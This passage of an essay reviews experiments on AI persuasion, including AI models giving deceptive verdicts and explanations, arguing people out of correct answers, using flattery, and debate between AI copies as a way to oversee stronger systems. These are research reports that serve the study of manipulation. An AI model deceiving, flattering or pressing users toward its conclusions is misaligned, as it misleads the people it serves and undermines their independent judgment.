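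A better test would define quality without relying on anyone's reaction. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) used logic to do this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. In their study, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw AI feedback and could revise their answer. Some saw only a true-or-false verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. The feedback was honest for some headlines and deceptive for others.

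Some of the explanations were logically valid, meaning that they would guarantee the verdict if they were true. For the headline "New law bans petrol cars", the explanation "This is false because parliament has passed no law about cars" is valid, but "This is false because most drivers oppose a ban" is not.

Deceptive AI verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. About 70% of the total effect came from the verdict alone, which gave people nothing to weigh except the AI's word.

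When the AI defended a false headline, people believed it less if the explanation was logically invalid, by an estimated 0.35 points. But when the AI attacked a true headline, invalid explanations did not reliably help people keep their belief, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Perhaps people noticed bad logic only in some cases, or a muddled explanation made them doubt any headline it accompanied.

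Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did. This doesn't show that lies make better arguments, because someone who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can raise the rating by only one point when the AI confirms the headline, but can lower it by three when the AI denies it.

Even if valid arguments clearly persuaded people more than invalid ones, that would show only that people respond to whether the premises support the conclusion, not to whether the premises are true. Someone could reject every invalid argument and still believe any valid one built on invented facts.

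Another approach is to compare an argument with no argument. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some of their 420 students a conversation with an AI adviser and others only a hint naming the supposedly correct answer. On the last question, the adviser always argued against a correct answer that the student was very confident in (95% on average). Of the students given the hint, 17% changed their minds, compared with 42% of those who had the conversation. So students were responding to something beyond the AI's assertion, although here it led them into error.

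Earlier questions in the same experiment offer better evidence that people weigh reasons. Among students who never learned the right answers, conversations changed minds 81% of the time when the AI was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Bare hints changed minds no more often when they were right (25%) than when they were wrong (32%). The right answers were apparently no more plausible in themselves, and students favoured them only when they could discuss the answers.

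But this analysis was exploratory. On these questions, each student's adviser was either always right or always wrong, so growing trust or suspicion may explain part of the gap, which was only 65% to 59% on the first question. These students were also confident of their own answers. When people were unsure, the AI persuaded them of true and false answers equally well.

An observer can also keep the argument the same and vary something that is not a reason. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. This is a correlation, but a researcher could test whether flattery causes persuasion by adding a compliment to half of the conversations. If the savings user found the same facts about the lease more convincing after being told she was shrewd, that would be a sign of susceptibility.

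### Taking the evidence back

Someone who believes a claim because of certain evidence should reconsider when she learns that the evidence was invented. After the bunking conversations, Costello and colleagues revealed the deception and used a second AI conversation to correct the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, which used standard GPT-4o, it fell 14.6 points, to 3.2 below.

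People who weigh evidence would react to the correction like this, but so would people who follow whoever spoke last. The correction was also a conversation with a persuasive AI, and the researchers announced along with it that the first AI had lied. Some participants may have just given the answer the researchers had endorsed.

People who heard only the debunking AI finished 12.1 points below their starting level in the first experiment and 12.9 below it in the second. People who heard the false case and then the correction finished about 6 points higher than that in the first experiment and about 10 points higher in the second. If everyone had simply followed the latest speaker, the two groups should have finished in about the same place.

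The false claims may have kept some influence after people knew they were false, which would count against responsiveness. But people who have just learned that one AI lied to them have a good reason to trust the next one less. The correction may also have made a weaker case, because it focused on rebutting the first AI's claims, while the debunking AI could choose the best evidence against the theory.

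Researchers could tell some participants only that the AI had made up its evidence. If their belief still fell well below its original level, they would probably be reacting to the researchers' disapproval.

People can also learn from an adviser's mistakes if someone points them out. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the last question, an AI that had been right four times talked 67% of these students out of a correct answer, compared with only 21% for an AI that had been wrong four times. Among students who never saw the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

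A person who keeps following a bad adviser isn't necessarily susceptible, because she may be unable to discover the mistakes. But even people who saw the correct answers did not fully adjust to an adviser's record. In the first experiment, where students had little confidence in their own answer to the last question, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them. Each question had only two possible answers, so this record was a reason to choose the answer the AI opposed.

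### Waiting for the effect to fade

One possible test is whether the change lasts, since a person who changed her mind for good reasons might stay persuaded, while someone who merely gave in might soon drift back. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants from their comparison of AI with human experts, and 2,782 of them rated the same British policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

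Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please the researchers. They also note that attitudes people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster. If the AI gained its lead by leaving people little time to think of objections, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' did. Instead, about 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans'.

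The comparison is weak, though. The margin of error for the human effect runs from below zero to 1.9 points, so the original effect could have disappeared or as much as a quarter of it could have lasted. The researchers also had not preregistered the follow-up.

Even precise figures wouldn't settle much, because a responsive person's belief can be short-lived. Suppose the savings user drops the plan because of the lease, then returns to it in the spring because her friend has negotiated a better one. She responded to a reason both times. A susceptible user might oppose the plan for years because no skilled persuader argues for it.

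Forgetting makes persistence even harder to interpret. People can remember a conclusion after they have forgotten the argument for it, and a false belief can last as long as a true one. Researchers would learn more from a follow-up survey if they also asked people for their reasons. They could then tell some participants that a fact they had relied on was out of date, and see whether those participants changed their views more than the rest.

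### Hearing both sides

A one-sided persuader has an advantage that disappears when someone equally skilled argues the other side. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a judge so that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the mixed results that followed.

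In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates helped judges when the debaters could read a text the judges couldn't see. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges and found no consistent benefit from debate when the debaters had no such private information. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues studied how judges' existing beliefs affect what they learn from debates. Their human judges gained less than those in a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues.

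The 2026 study recruited 507 people for five versions of the task. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In the main version, people then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words, and chose again.

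Before the debate, 41.3% of participants chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Other participants questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, which was equally likely to be true or false. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but they became more confident.

Because the debaters were copies of one model, the one defending the truth was no more skilled than the other. Judges who followed only the better performance would have chosen the true statement about half the time. The debate group did somewhat better than that. Its improvement is less impressive than it looks, though, because the group began below 50%, and a debate that confused everyone into guessing would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points.

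In another version, people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. The evidence that people were somewhat sensitive to the truth is stronger when Carro and colleagues combine the main group with others who read the same kind of debate. In the combined group, 61.3% chose correctly, as did 74% of those who were at least 75% confident.

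Judgments seem to lean toward the truth when the debaters are equally skilled, although about two in five people still choose the false side. The study doesn't show what happens when the false side has the better debater. Researchers could test this by having a strong model defend the false statement against a weak model defending the true one. If most judges switched to the false side, they would be following the stronger debater.

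The order of speakers matters too. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time because earlier work suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. An observer of the savings user would also need to account for order. If she opposes the plan after hearing her friend and then the assistant, she might have supported it had they spoken in the opposite order.

### Asking instead of arguing

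AI seems to gain much of its advantage over human persuaders by overwhelming people with claims, which a chatbot that only asks questions can't do. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested such a chatbot with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, most of whom had some doubts about it. In street epistemology, the questioner explores how someone came to hold a belief instead of disputing it. The chatbot asked people for their reasons for believing the theory and then for their reservations.

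Two other groups did not use the chatbot. One wrote down reasons for believing a theory, and the other wrote down reservations about it. Another group wrote down reservations about an ordinary belief, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Belief fell in all four groups, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance.

People might have become less sure for a good reason. Someone who tries to explain how officials could have kept a secret for fifty years may find that she can't, and that is a reason for doubt. She would then be responding to a reason that no one else gave her.

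But the belief about spicy food fell as well, so the questions may lower people's confidence in whatever they are asked about. Meyer and colleagues warn that such a chatbot could weaken true beliefs too. They also had no group that rated a belief twice without reflecting on it. They had chosen people who gave a fairly high first rating, and some of those people had probably rated the belief higher than they usually would, so their second ratings would tend to be lower even without the questions.

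A better test would compare beliefs that people can defend well with beliefs they can't. If the savings user has studied the restaurant's accounts but knows nothing about the lease, questions should make her less sure about the lease and leave her view of the accounts mostly unchanged. If she becomes equally unsure about both, she is probably reacting to the questioning itself.

People who held firm in this experiment are hard to classify. Belief did not fall detectably among those most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, or among those who said it was extremely important that their belief be accurate. It seems odd that people who care most about accuracy would be least willing to reconsider, and Meyer and colleagues suspect that the second group was reporting how sure they were that their belief was accurate.

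### What an assistant could do in one conversation

Suppose the savings user has just told her assistant that she won't invest. The assistant could ask her to explain in her own words what decided it. An answer like "If the restaurant closes in its second year, I'd still owe eight years' rent" would be a good sign, especially if the assistant had mentioned only the length of the lease, because she would have worked out the consequence herself. An answer like "You said it was risky" would suggest that she deferred to the assistant.

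The assistant could also ask her to rank its arguments. If she ranks the lease far above a minor complaint about the décor, she shows some sensitivity to how much each argument supports the conclusion. This is a more honest version of the experiments on argument quality, because the assistant doesn't have to deliberately include a bad argument to see whether it persuades her.

Her answers could still mislead, because an articulate person can invent a good reason after giving in, and someone who weighed the lease carefully may struggle to explain her reasoning. In the debunking experiments, people whose belief had weakened mostly credited facts and evidence, but that doesn't show whether those who gave better explanations would also have resisted a bad argument.

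Next, the assistant could ask what would change her mind back. If the lease decided the matter, she might say she would reconsider if she could leave after a year without penalty. "Nothing" would be a worse answer, and so would "if you told me it was fine". The assistant could also ask about investing a tenth of her savings, or about a restaurant with twenty years of healthy accounts. Her answers would begin to show the pattern across possible cases that Fischer and Ravizza look for.

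The weakness here is that she can only predict what she would do. Like the compulsive gambler, she might recognise a good reason and still fail to act on it. None of the experiments described here tested whether people's answers to such questions predict how they respond when the facts really change.

Checking a claim is a better-supported test. The user could check the claim that matters most to her decision against the lease, or ask a solicitor. Her response to the result is more informative than the result itself. If she dropped the plan only because she believed the landlord could evict tenants at a month's notice, but the lease doesn't allow this, she should reconsider.

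The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people adjust when they learn an adviser was wrong. But their participants received a definite answer immediately and for free, whereas the user may have to wait for a solicitor and pay for an opinion that leaves some doubt.

She could also hear the case for investing from her friend or a different AI system. If the same assistant wrote both cases, it could make one weak without her noticing. Both sides should have to make only accurate claims, since that restriction made it harder for an AI to promote a false theory. The evidence from human judges is encouraging, but it comes from factual questions with known answers. Whether to back a friend also depends on what she values, which a debate experiment can't score as right or wrong.

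The assistant should not judge how well she did. If she accurately repeats something false it told her about the lease, it will count that as understanding. It may also rate her more highly for using its phrases. And if its developer rewards it for changing minds, it has been trained to produce the outcome it would be grading. Its mistakes would favour users who accepted what it told them, just as counting agreement as competence would.

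A separate reader could grade a user's answers without knowing which side the assistant had taken. The reader should also grade answers from users who refused to change their minds, so that nobody gets a better grade just for agreeing with the assistant.

Giving this job to a second AI would not automatically solve the problem. When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges, reading debates raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer would first need to test the grading model on answers from people whose ability to reject bad arguments had already been measured.
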